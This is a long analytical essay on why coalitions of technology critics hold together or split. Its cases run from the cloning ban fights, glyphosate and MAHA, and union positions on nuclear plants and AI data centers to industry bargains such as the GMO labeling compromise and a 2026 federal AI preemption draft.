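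The moderate letter lost signers too. The National Right to Life Committee, the largest anti-abortion group, was running advertisements that boasted of support from environmental and women's health organizations. The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew because he thought the advertisements had changed the political meaning of his signature. The political theorist Michael Walzer withdrew because he felt too closely aligned with Sam Brownback, the Republican sponsor of the full ban. Neither had come to support cloning, but both saw how anti-abortion campaigners would use their names.

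Norsigian had tried to separate cloning from abortion, but few people on either side wanted to. Supporters of abortion rights hesitated to criticize embryo research for fear of seeming to concede that embryos had rights. In May 2002 a group of clergy told senators that anti-abortion voters would remember the senators' votes on cloning (Fagan 2002, *Clergy tell senators support depends on cloning ban*).

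Stem cells divided the right as well. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican who opposed abortion, supported research cloning because of the treatments it might produce. A former science adviser to Ronald Reagan criticized the proposed bans, according to *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows*.

### The ban that nine in ten people wanted

Almost everyone in this fight opposed reproductive cloning. A Gallup poll in May 2002 found Americans against it by 90 to 8 percent, and against research cloning by 61 to 34. Congress could have banned reproductive cloning while it continued to debate research cloning.

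The anti-abortion side would not accept that. A law against implanting cloned embryos, but not against making them, would in effect require researchers to destroy every embryo they made. NRL News' *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning* (2002) reports that National Right to Life told senators it would regard such a law as far worse than none. The biotechnology industry treated even a moratorium on research as a ban. Brownback and the leading Democrats also rejected a moratorium in March. By June Brownback was testing support for one, but neither side had the 60 votes needed to end debate.

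That month Brownback proposed a narrower ban, on patenting human clones, in line with the religious leaders' position in 1995. He wanted to attach it to a terrorism insurance bill, but the Senate voted 65 to 31 to limit debate, which kept out unrelated amendments, according to Russo's *Cloning ban delayed*. The House passed a full ban again in 2003, by 241 to 155, but the Senate again did not vote on it.

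The Center for Genetics and Society blames abortion politics and the biotechnology lobby. The center had organized the moratorium letter, so it had reason to blame others, but the voting records support its claim about abortion. The alliance also mattered less to the outcome than its publicity suggested, since the House had passed the first ban six months before most of the alliance's left-wing members signed anything.

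### Why nobody marched against long life

Critics of life extension had no bill to divide them, but they also had no particular procedure to ban, because research on ageing looks much like research on cancer or heart disease. Kass, Fukuyama, Callahan and McKibben disagreed about what was wrong with living to 150. The opponents of cloning had also disagreed about what was wrong with cloning, but they managed a joint statement because they could all say that Congress should make a specific procedure a crime. *Beyond Therapy*, an article in Commentary, a magazine sympathetic to Kass, contrasted his council's report on cloning with the "diffuse and sometimes abstruse" concerns of its later report, which covered life extension. The Ayn Rand Institute's hostile *Council on Bioethics Antagonistic to Man's Well-Being* called the later report ominous but "little noted".

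Life extension also posed little immediate threat to anyone. Farmers in Wyhl could see the building site, and a woman who sold her eggs would take the hormones herself. The harms of life extension would fall decades later, on people who might be enjoying their extra years. Organizers would have had to ask volunteers to campaign against longer lives for themselves and their parents. Kass himself began a lecture on the subject by proposing a toast to biomedicine (Kass 2003).

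### From modified seeds to MAHA

Some of the opposition to modified crops, which many people still think of as a cause of the left, has moved into Donald Trump's coalition through campaigns against glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup. Farmers plant many modified crops because they survive glyphosate, so people who campaigned against the seeds often campaigned against the spray as well. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then an environmental lawyer and a Democrat, helped win a landmark case for a groundskeeper who blamed Roundup for his cancer. In 2024 Kennedy gave up his own run for president and endorsed Trump, who later made him health secretary. Many of Kennedy's supporters followed him into Trump's coalition under the slogan "Make America Healthy Again", or MAHA.

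Some critics of Monsanto refused to support the alliance. O'Brien writes in *Bayer's Web of Influence* that she could not support it after years of watching Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018.

The quarrels began in 2025. A commission under Kennedy raised concerns about glyphosate in May, but its September report offered no meaningful regulation of pesticides. That disappointed Zen Honeycutt, who had founded Moms Across America to campaign for labels on modified food, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Is the MAHA – MAGA alliance fraying* (2025). Malkan's *Pesticide lobby touts MAHA report rollback as its biggest win of 2025* (2026) reports that the pesticide makers' trade association called its campaign to influence the commission its "most significant accomplishment" of the year. In December activists drew up a petition to have Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental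 Protection Agency, fired. He promised them a formal agenda but had not produced it seven months later, according to the Associated Press' *EPA promised a Make America Healthy Again agenda* (2026).

In February 2026 Trump declared glyphosate essential to national defense and gave American producers some legal immunity (Farm Policy News, *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production*, 2026). Kennedy said he had made his opinions clear but understood that the administration considered it a national security issue (E&E News, *Kennedy says he knew about glyphosate executive order in advance*).

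MAHA's best-known figures then rallied on the steps of the Supreme Court on April 27, while the justices heard Bayer argue, with the administration's support, that people with cancer could not sue it in state courts for failing to warn them. Members of Congress questioned Kennedy that month about the administration's record on pesticides, and one of his answers was "It's not my agency" (Stone, 2026, *The MAHA movement is mad about the weedkiller glyphosate and Trump's EPA*).

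Environmental groups also opposed Bayer, as did members of both parties in Congress, who removed limits on pesticide lawsuits from a farm bill around the end of April, according to Political Bytes (2026). In June, however, the Supreme Court gave Bayer most of what it wanted, ruling seven to two that federal rules on pesticide labels preempt state claims that a company should have added a warning. Hours later Trump signed an order promoting alternatives to pesticides, but The New Republic found no new money or powers in it.

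The administration did give MAHA's supporters something when it put more than $1 billion into regenerative farming, which needs fewer chemicals. Horn-Muller (2026), in *Trump tried to appease MAHA's fury over Roundup. It backfired*, describes growing disenchantment among MAHA voters in July. They can still vote for the same party if they agree with it on other issues, and many people joined MAHA because of vaccines or food additives.

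### From transhumanism to data centers

Joe Allen came to AI through transhumanism. He rigged concert lights until the pandemic ended that work, then wrote about technology and became "transhumanism editor" of Bannon's podcast, *War Room*. He defines transhumanism much as Hughes would, but opposes it. He gave his definition to Nicole Shanahan, Kennedy's former running mate, in an interview that Blaze Media summarized, so this branch of the right has at least some contact with MAHA.

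Kass had also objected to treating human limits as faults to engineer away, but he was writing about treatments nobody could buy, and Allen's audiences had chatbots at home. At a Baptist megachurch in Dallas in March 2026, Allen told several hundred people that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a religion of AI. *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* (Gold) reports that Bannon had encouraged him to go on the road. By September Allen was talking about schools, billionaires and data centers. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Ben Smith, 2026) describes his debate with the investor Joe Lonsdale, in which he called AI programs "algorithmic immigrants" that had already invaded other companies and said he wanted the government to step in.

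This explains why Allen and Bannon were hostile to AI early, but probably not why so many conservatives now agree with them. A Trump supporter whom Gold interviewed at the church wanted AI to slow down because she worried about jobs.

Allen helped start Humans First, which initially tried to organize the left and right together. In March 2026 more than fifty people met in a New York church. The three organizers who spoke had left-wing backgrounds, and Allen sat in the back corner, according to Spitfire News. They wanted politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies. A month later the group announced that it was for "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that left and right used different words and worked in completely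 different ways.

There may have been a more practical reason. Republicans controlled Washington, and the group had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which fed conservative suspicions that the group was a front. An openly conservative group had a better chance of reaching Trump. In May it organized the Trump loyalists' letter on testing AI models, according to Axios. The safety camp also wants such tests, so the two sides still share that demand even though their joint organization has ended.

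### Which demands held

| Demand | Did the allies stay together? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End patents on genes and animals, 1995 | Yes, but politicians never tested them | Patents continued |
| Ban all human cloning, 2001–2003 | No, many left-wing signers withdrew | The House passed it twice and the Senate never voted |
| Keep state AI laws, 2025 | Yes | The Senate removed the federal moratorium, 99 to 1 |
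| Keep lawsuits against pesticide makers, 2026 | Yes | Congress removed the limits, then the Supreme Court imposed similar ones |

The allies held together in Congress on AI laws and pesticides, where they only had to stop something. People who want to strike a clause from a bill can vote against it without agreeing on what should replace it. The cloning alliance wanted a new law and had to agree on what it would cover, which depended on the status of the embryo. Four cases can't establish a rule, and the defensive alliances also had less time to fall out.

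Their opponents could also turn to the courts after losing in Congress. The administration helped Bayer win in court what the company had failed to get from Congress. In December 2025, Trump created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, five months after the Senate had voted to let those laws stand.

Child safety may be the issue most likely to divide an AI alliance, as abortion divided the one on cloning. Most people at the New York meeting said they were worried about mass surveillance. But Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission before a child could use a companion chatbot, and according to Spitfire News, this would probably mean checking everyone's identity. Gage finds the same disagreement among child safety and digital rights groups. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties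 group, signed a letter against age checks with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that favors small government. If AI's critics split over this, each side would include people from both the left and the right.

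## Do unions stay when the technology also brings jobs?

The alliance against cloning split over the status of embryos, but unions have usually split from a technology's other critics over jobs. Building a nuclear reactor or a large data center gives construction workers good wages, sometimes for years, and their unions have mostly supported it. Few of these unions left an alliance of critics, because few had joined one. It is harder to say whether unions will stay in an alliance when their members do other jobs.

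### Reactors as building sites

Building a large American nuclear plant in the 1970s took many years and, at its peak, employed several thousand pipefitters, electricians, boilermakers and ironworkers. The AFL-CIO supported nuclear power, and its construction unions campaigned for it. In 1976 they helped defeat Proposition 15, a California ballot measure that would have made reactors much harder to build and run. Two years later they signed a national agreement with several large contractors that ruled out strikes on nuclear sites.

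Some other unions opposed the industry, as the United Auto Workers had in 1956 when they contested the reactor near Detroit. William Winpisinger, president of the Machinists, was the best-known labor critic of the late 1970s. The United Mine Workers had reason to agree with him because their members dug the coal that reactors would replace.

The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers were in a more awkward position because some of their members worked in the nuclear industry. One was Karen Silkwood, a technician at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, who collected evidence that the plant was unsafe. She died in a car crash in 1974 on her way to meet a reporter and a union official. She became a heroine to opponents of nuclear power, but a union can want a plant to be safer without wanting it to close.

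Environmentalists for Full Employment, a small Washington group founded in 1975, tried to counter the utilities' argument that nuclear power was good for jobs. Its best-known organizer, Richard Grossman, thought employers used the threat of layoffs to turn workers against environmental rules, a tactic he and Richard Kazis later called "job blackmail". The group also argued that building reactors would employ fewer people than spending the same money on insulating houses and fitting solar heaters, because so much of a reactor's cost goes on equipment and interest.

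That arithmetic was plausible, but it didn't help an individual pipefitter. The insulation jobs would have gone to other people, often in other towns and without a union contract. Nobody had promised to pay for those jobs, while the reactor was already under construction.

Union critics tried to deal with this in October 1980, when hundreds of union members met in Pittsburgh for the first National Labor Conference for Safe Energy and Full Employment. The mine workers', machinists' and auto workers' unions were among its backers. The organizers opposed nuclear power and demanded jobs, including for workers whose plants closed. In March 1981, on the second anniversary of the Three Mile Island accident, unions led thousands of marchers in nearby Harrisburg.

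The conference showed that environmentalists could find union allies, but mainly in unions that did not build reactors. Utilities had already stopped ordering new reactors by then, so it is hard to credit the conference with any cancellation. Winpisinger led another alliance, the Citizen/Labor Energy Coalition, which campaigned on fuel prices and largely avoided nuclear power because its member unions disagreed about it.

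### A closing date for Diablo Canyon

A better test came in June 2016, when environmental groups, a union and a utility agreed to close Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant. The environmental groups included Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Local 1245 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) represented workers at the plant. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that owned the plant, promised not to renew the reactors' licenses when they expired in 2024 and 2025, and to replace the plant's output with energy efficiency and sources that emit no greenhouse gases.

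About 1,500 people worked at Diablo Canyon. The agreement set aside roughly $350 million for them, all of which PG&E's customers would pay. The money was mostly for bonuses for staying until the plant closed, with some for retraining. The bonuses also mattered to the public, because a plant is less safe if it loses its experienced operators years before it closes.

In January 2018 the state's utility regulator approved the closure but allowed only about $220 million for the workers. The legislature restored the full amount that September, with support from the union and environmental groups. The environmental groups' support is decent evidence of a real alliance, because they already had their closing dates and could have left the union to fight for the money by itself.

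But Local 1245 had never decided that nuclear power was bad. It expected the plant to close and wanted good terms. After rolling blackouts in August 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom began to worry about losing California's largest power station. In September 2022 the legislature voted by a huge margin to let Diablo Canyon run until 2030 and to lend PG&E up to $1.4 billion. The union supported the extension and the environmental groups opposed it. Friends of the Earth sued to hold PG&E to the 2016 agreement, and a judge dismissed the case in 2023.

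The alliance had lasted six years, until the state offered the workers jobs, which were better than compensation for job losses. It would be unfair to call the union's choice a betrayal, because members would soon replace leaders who turned down jobs to honor a deal about losing them.

Campaigners against data centers would find the Diablo Canyon agreement difficult to copy. PG&E knew who worked at the plant and could give them eight years' notice. A finished data center employs relatively few people, so the workers with the most to lose from a moratorium are electricians and plumbers who move from site to site. They would lose jobs on buildings that nobody has started, which makes it hard for a fund to compensate them. Other construction projects could replace that work if someone paid for them.

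### Electricians and office workers

For many construction workers in 2026, data centers were the only growing part of the market. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that, excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8 percent lower than a year before. In July data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all the growth in nonresidential building. IBEW Local 26, whose members build data centers in Northern Virginia, has had far more hours of work and has taken on hundreds of apprentices.

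AI companies have made agreements with the building trades. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a training partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 construction unions. In April NABTU announced a labor agreement for a data center campus in Michigan that is part of Stargate, the building program of OpenAI and its partners. The agreements may have strengthened construction unions' opposition to moratoriums, but they probably didn't create it, since the same unions wanted reactors in the 1970s for the jobs.

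The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is harder to classify. In July 2025 it announced an academy to train schoolteachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But it has signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration and helps fund Guardrails Alliance. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Bernie Sanders presented legislation for a national moratorium on data centers, but Mills Rodrigo notes that she later said her union did not support one.

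Among other unions, National Nurses United, the flight attendants' union and the American Association of University Professors back the moratorium bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). The professors' association is affiliated with the AFT, so the disagreement also exists within the teachers' union.

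Union officials have disagreed publicly about data centers. In August, Don Slaiman, political coordinator of the electricians' union Local 26, wrote in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in the *Guardian* in September that labor should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. Each had a fair view of his own members' prospects, since electricians earn wages during construction and the technology affects office workers later.

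About seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center built in their area. Mills Rodrigo concludes that American labor can't use this opposition unless it settles this argument or overrules some of its most powerful unions. He is probably right about the AFL-CIO as a whole, but individual unions don't need its permission to take a side, and several did that autumn.

### The permitting act of 2026

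On September 30, 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators presented the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a bill to speed up federal permits for energy and other infrastructure. Its supporters and opponents agreed that it would reshape the country, according to *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (Treisman, 2026).

The law limits how long environmental reviews can take, what they can cover and how opponents can challenge permits in court. It also protects existing permits, which renewable energy companies wanted because the Trump administration had been obstructing their projects. Other provisions are meant to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*).

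The alliance behind the bill was broader than any that AI's critics have assembled. More than a hundred national organizations, including the main lobbies for oil and for wind and solar power, signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). The signers also included Associated Builders and Contractors, which mostly represents nonunion firms, and the Association of Union Constructors, whose members hire union labor. No union was on the national list. The climate groups C2ES Action and Ceres organized a separate letter with the think tank Third Way, and it had 85 signers, according to WebWire's *More Than 80 Organizations Urge Congress* (2026).

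The construction unions ran their own campaign. The Laborers, with about 540,000 members, called on the House to pass the Senate-approved permitting bill before the end of the year, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Laborers' union urges House to pass Senate-approved permitting bill* (2026). On the day of the House vote, the Boilermakers gave members a script for calling their representatives. It is about permitting delays that "stall the projects that put Boilermakers to work", and doesn't mention AI. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026) promises more power plants, including nuclear ones, and lists NABTU and the AFL-CIO as supporters.

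The opponents included the League of Conservation Voters and other large environmental groups, public health groups, and Native American tribes, who would lose influence over historic preservation reviews. Environmentalists were on both sides (Boudreau, 2026, *Senate clears permitting reform after a bitter split among greens*). The AI Now Institute, from the AI ethics camp, called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and said it would take away the few powers local, state and tribal authorities had over technology companies (*AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026).

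Several unions also opposed the bill, including National Nurses United, the National Education Association (NEA) and some public employees' unions, according to *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson, a climate campaigner, says the bill threatened the jobs of tens of thousands of federal workers, which would give the public employees a reason as practical as the Boilermakers'.

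The West Coast dockworkers' union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), wrote to the House on November 30. The union accepted the need for efficient permits but objected to tighter deadlines and to data centers on public land. It also warned that courts could no longer stop a project solely because an agency had broken the rules on environmental or historic review, if the agency was correcting the violation (ILWU, 2026). The flight attendants' president, Sara Nelson, wrote the next day. She argued that voters had just rejected an agenda written by technology and fossil fuel executives, and asked Congress to start again in January, when the House would have many more Democrats.

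The fight over public land made the connection with AI explicit. Developers had proposed at least 17 data center campuses on federal land in six western states, according to a conservation group's press release, *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed an amendment to ban data centers on federal land, but the senators managing the bill left it off their list of possible votes. Alan Armstrong, one of the bill's Republican negotiators, told the Senate that the country's leadership in AI would suffer if the bill failed.

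The Senate voted to end debate by 73 to 25 on November 9 and by 70 to 27 on November 16, then passed the bill by 62 to 33 on November 19. Fifteen members of the Democratic caucus voted for it and 31 against, according to Johansson (2026), in *Senate Permitting Bill*. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176. Forty-six Democrats voted for it, while 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). The bill would have failed if 37 of those 46 Democrats had voted against it.

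President Trump signed the bill on December 3, a month after voters sided against data centers in nearly all the local ballot measures about them. Union support probably made it easier for some Democrats to vote for the bill while their House leaders voted against it. But the renewable energy industry also wanted the bill, and we can't tell from the votes which of the two influenced a given Democrat.

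The supporters wanted the law for different reasons and may now fall out over it. One Democratic sponsor, Sheldon Whitehouse, wanted more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). Geman expects lobbying over how federal agencies apply the law, including what data centers pay to use the grid. The construction unions have less reason to care who wins, since their members can build either gas plants or wind farms.

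### Ten unions and a simple rule

If interests determine who allies with whom, a union's position should be predictable from its members' work. A simple rule might be that unions favor the AI construction boom if their members build data centers or power plants, oppose it if AI could take over their members' tasks, and stay out of the argument if AI barely affects their members.

The table applies this rule to ten unions. The evidence for their actual positions is the fight over the permitting act, the moratorium bill, and union officials' public statements.

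| Union | What AI does to members' work | Prediction | Position in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilermakers | Brings work on power plants | Favor | Supported the act | Hit |
| Laborers | Brings construction work | Favor | Supported the act | Hit |
| Electricians (IBEW Local 26) | Brings construction work | Favor | Official defended data centers | Hit |
| Office workers (OPEIU) | Could take over clerical tasks | Oppose | President opposed building data centers | Hit |
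| Professors (AAUP) | Could take over some teaching and grading | Oppose | Backed the moratorium bill | Hit |
| Schoolteachers (NEA) | Could take over some tutoring and grading | Oppose | Opposed the act | Hit |
| Schoolteachers (AFT) | Could take over some tutoring and grading | Oppose | Did not support a national moratorium | Miss |
| Dockworkers (ILWU) | Could run cranes and vehicles | Oppose | Opposed the act | Hit |
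| Nurses (NNU) | Little, since most care is physical | Stay out | Backed the moratorium bill and opposed the act | Miss |
| Flight attendants (AFA) | Little | Stay out | Backed the moratorium bill and opposed the act | Miss |

Seven of the ten predictions were correct, but some of those seven are weaker evidence than they seem. The three construction unions all belong to NABTU and tend to take the same positions, so they are closer to one correct prediction than three. The dockworkers opposed the act as predicted, but their letter was about rivers, public land and the right to object, and did not mention machines replacing workers.

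Knowing whether AI threatens members' jobs hardly helps predict a union's position. Of the five unions whose members' tasks AI could take over, four opposed the boom, as did both unions that AI barely affects. A cruder rule, that construction unions are in favor and all others are against, correctly predicts the positions of nine out of ten. That score is weak evidence for the rule, because it is easy to find a rule that fits once the positions are known.

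Some of the sorting is also debatable. Hospitals use software to monitor patients and decide how many nurses they need, so a nurse might reasonably say that AI threatens the job. Moving the nurses into the group whose jobs are threatened would raise the original score to eight. Every union in the table has also taken a public position, so a prediction that a union would stay out could not have been right. A fairer test would start from a complete list of unions, including those that have said nothing.

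The two teachers' unions are the most instructive pair. Their members do much the same work, so the work alone can't explain why their positions differ. The AFT takes money from AI companies for its academy and belongs to the AFL-CIO along with the building trades, while the NEA is independent. Either fact might explain the difference, but the nurses and flight attendants are also in the AFL-CIO, and membership didn't stop them. The two positions are also not quite comparable, because the AFT's is about a moratorium and the NEA's is about the permitting act, and a union could consistently oppose both.

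The flight attendants fit the interest view worst. An AI system can't do the part of their job that involves evacuating an aircraft, and a moratorium on data centers would not raise their pay. Nelson's letter is about who has a say in decisions, which is close to the AI Populists' view. Her union seems to have acted on that view without much to gain.

Organizers seeking support for a moratorium probably won't get it from construction unions, but other unions may be worth asking even if AI poses little threat to their members' jobs. Nelson also proposed federal minimum standards for good, safe jobs, along with local negotiations that would give workers and residents a share of the benefits from data centers. Construction unions could support those standards, but where they already have labor agreements with the companies, they need less help from the flight attendants to get them.

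## What a deal with industry or government does to an alliance

The Sierra Club agreed with PG&E on opening the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant fifty years before environmental groups agreed with the company on closing it. The earlier agreement divided the club for years. A company or government that faces a group of critics can often offer something that some of them want, and the critics then have to decide whether to accept only part of what they asked for.

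### The dunes and the canyon

In the early 1960s PG&E planned to build a nuclear plant on the Nipomo Dunes, on the coast of central California. The Sierra Club, which then worked mainly to protect wild scenery, wanted the dunes to become a park. Will Siri, the club's president, negotiated with PG&E, which offered to build farther up the coast at Diablo Canyon instead.

The club's directors accepted in May 1966, on conditions that included no harm to marine life. Most of them had never seen Diablo Canyon, but they had respectable reasons. The club had no policy against nuclear power. Siri, a biophysicist, thought reactors did less damage than the dams the club was fighting in the Grand Canyon. PG&E already owned land in the dunes and was going to build somewhere nearby. If the club had rejected every site, it would have had little say in the choice.

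Martin Litton, a director who was abroad during the vote, knew the canyon and considered it one of the last unspoiled pieces of the California coast. He tried to reverse the decision, and David Brower, the club's executive director, supported him. Brower regretted for the rest of his life a similar bargain from the 1950s, when the club kept a dam out of Dinosaur National Monument but did not fight another at Glen Canyon. Some opponents also doubted that reactors were safe, though most of the argument was about scenery.

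In a 1967 referendum the members upheld the bargain by about two to one. The following year a board with new members declared it a mistake. By then the directors were also fighting over Brower's spending and his habit of acting without their approval. In April 1969 he and his allies lost the board election badly, and he resigned the next month. He founded Friends of the Earth that year with a large donation from Robert Anderson, the head of an oil company, so he evidently didn't object to taking money from industry.

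Diablo Canyon was only one cause of Brower's break with the Sierra Club, which happened within one organization rather than between allies. Brower also left Friends of the Earth, in 1986, after more fights about money and control. The split still mattered to the later movement, because Friends of the Earth campaigned against nuclear power from its early years, while the Sierra Club did not oppose new reactors until 1974. The deal achieved what Siri wanted, since nobody built a reactor on the dunes and much of the land is now protected.

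### A safety checklist from DuPont

In September 2005 the conservation group Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund) and the chemical company DuPont began writing a voluntary procedure for companies to judge the risks of nanomaterials. A company would describe a material and its intended use, trace it from manufacture to disposal, evaluate the risks, compare ways to manage them, record a decision, and review that decision as new information came in.

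Environmental Defense often worked with companies and hoped that nanotechnology would help with renewable energy and pollution. The best argument for the procedure was that it could change what a company did. According to Environmental Defense (2007), DuPont tried it on three materials, including a form of iron it was considering for cleaning up groundwater. The procedure raised questions about where the iron particles would go and whether they were safe to handle, and DuPont decided not to pursue the material until it had answers. DuPont's vice president, Linda Fisher, said the company did not see the procedure as a substitute for regulation.

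Twenty groups, including Greenpeace, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the AFL-CIO and the United Steelworkers, signed the Civil Society-Labor Coalition's *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007), which rejected the plan before it was final. They thought voluntary schemes had often delayed or weakened real rules, and they had stayed out of the drafting because they believed even "skeptical participation" would help to legitimize the result. *Nanotech Critics Warn Against Industry Self-Regulation* (Chen 2007) points out that the plan let producers go ahead despite incomplete information. Friends of the Earth could hardly accept that, because it wanted to keep further products off the market until researchers had done more safety studies.

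The signers objected to a company helping to write the first draft of its own regulation, but not to all dealings with companies. Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council both signed the 2016 agreement with PG&E.

Environmental Defense and DuPont published the final version in June 2007. The joint principles for nanotechnology came out a month later, and at least a dozen of the 20 groups were among the 44 that signed them. The deal did not split the coalition, because Environmental Defense had not belonged to it, and opposing the deal probably brought the other groups closer together.

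The critics were largely right to doubt voluntary schemes. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to volunteer information about their nanomaterials. A year later it estimated that companies had not reported about nine-tenths of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. But refusing DuPont's offer did not produce mandatory rules either, and the agency did not require companies to report until 2017.

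### A national label in place of Vermont's

Vermont's law requiring the words "produced with genetic engineering" on packages of genetically modified food took effect on July 1, 2016. Food companies wanted Congress to override it. In 2015 the House passed a bill to replace state rules with voluntary labels, but the Senate blocked a similar bill in March 2016. In June, Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, announced a compromise. Disclosure would be mandatory nationwide, but companies could use a symbol or a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. States would lose their labeling laws immediately, while the Department of Agriculture would have two years to write the national rules.

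The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, supported the compromise and had a reasonable case for doing so. A national law would reach far more people than Vermont's law did, and it would cover many foods containing meat, which Vermont had exempted. Campbell had complained that the state required a label on its SpaghettiOs but not on SpaghettiOs with meatballs. The association also feared that Congress would eventually pass the voluntary version instead. The law benefited the association's members too, by letting certified organic food carry a "non-GMO" claim without further proof.

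The Center for Food Safety, the Organic Consumers Association, and Food & Water Watch opposed the law. They argued that many shoppers had no smartphone or would not stop to scan a can of soup, and that the law set no federal penalty for companies that ignored it. They also thought they were already winning, because Campbell, General Mills and several other large companies had decided to print labels nationwide, which was easier than making separate packages for Vermont.

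Congress passed the compromise in July, and President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. The Organic Consumers Association accused leading organic companies of treachery. The soap maker Dr. Bronner's and an association of organic seed growers left the Organic Trade Association in protest. National labels with the word "bioengineered" became compulsory in 2022. That year, a federal judge ruled that the Department of Agriculture had not done enough for shoppers who could not use the codes.

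This split is the clearest of the three, because allies who had campaigned for the same labels stopped working together. It also fits the view that interests decide who allies with whom, because a weak label did little harm to organic companies. Shoppers who couldn't tell what was in ordinary food had one more reason to buy organic.

### Who pays for the bargain

A deal seems most likely to split an alliance when some members get what they want and others lose something they had already won. The organic companies gained a marketing claim, while the campaigners lost Vermont's labeling law. DuPont's procedure did not change any law, and its critics could carry on as before.

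Disagreement about what would happen without a deal deepens the split. Siri expected a reactor on the dunes, and the organic businesses expected a worse law from Congress. Their opponents thought that holding out would bring something better. Nobody could check these predictions at the time or find out who had been right after each deal was made.

### Audits in exchange for state laws

Two members of Congress have since made AI's critics an offer much like the labeling compromise. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the terms. AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths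 or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Federally licensed auditors would check on the companies, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

Trahan defended the trade in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, and called the draft "an opening bid". She said preemption without a meaningful federal standard would be a moratorium, which she would not sign. States could still regulate how people use AI in hiring, housing or health care. The three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the law, which it had never had to do with its 1996 law shielding websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

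Audits were largely the AI safety camp's own idea, so it should have been the easiest to persuade. Charlie Bullock, a researcher on the law of catastrophic AI risks, thought the draft's safety provisions were the best anyone had proposed at the federal level, but he concluded that the draft would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, compares the safety provisions with a new audit requirement in Illinois. In Illinois, each AI company pays its own auditor and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules, so he expected auditors to compete by causing companies the least trouble. A federal agency could set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of auditors who failed to meet them.

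The word "development" was a problem because it could cover state rules about how AI is used. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) argues that if a state forbade chatbots to help users build biological weapons, a company could obey only by training its model differently, and could therefore claim that the state was regulating development. Bullock reached a similar conclusion from court cases. In one, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. He thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override laws on chatbots for children.

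Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, added that the companies would not need to win such cases, because a state attorney general with a small budget might decide not to start one. Accounts differed on what the draft covered. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would leave the Illinois law alone, but Roll Call reported that Trahan's office had listed that law among those to be "federalized".

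### A bargain that nobody took

Almost all of AI's organized critics rejected the deal. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group concerned with AI safety, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits but told Roll Call that they did not justify the loss of state laws. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "disastrous". In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave it a "hard no", echoing the AFL-CIO. The previous November, the AFL-CIO's president had asked Congress to oppose any federal preemption (Shuler, 2025).

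Members of Congress also objected to the draft. A House commission on AI, whose co-chairs include the California Democrat Ted Lieu, rejected it the day it came out, saying in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft could not be "the basis for productive dialogue". The conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. The industry group NetChoice complained that the audits would endanger trade secrets.

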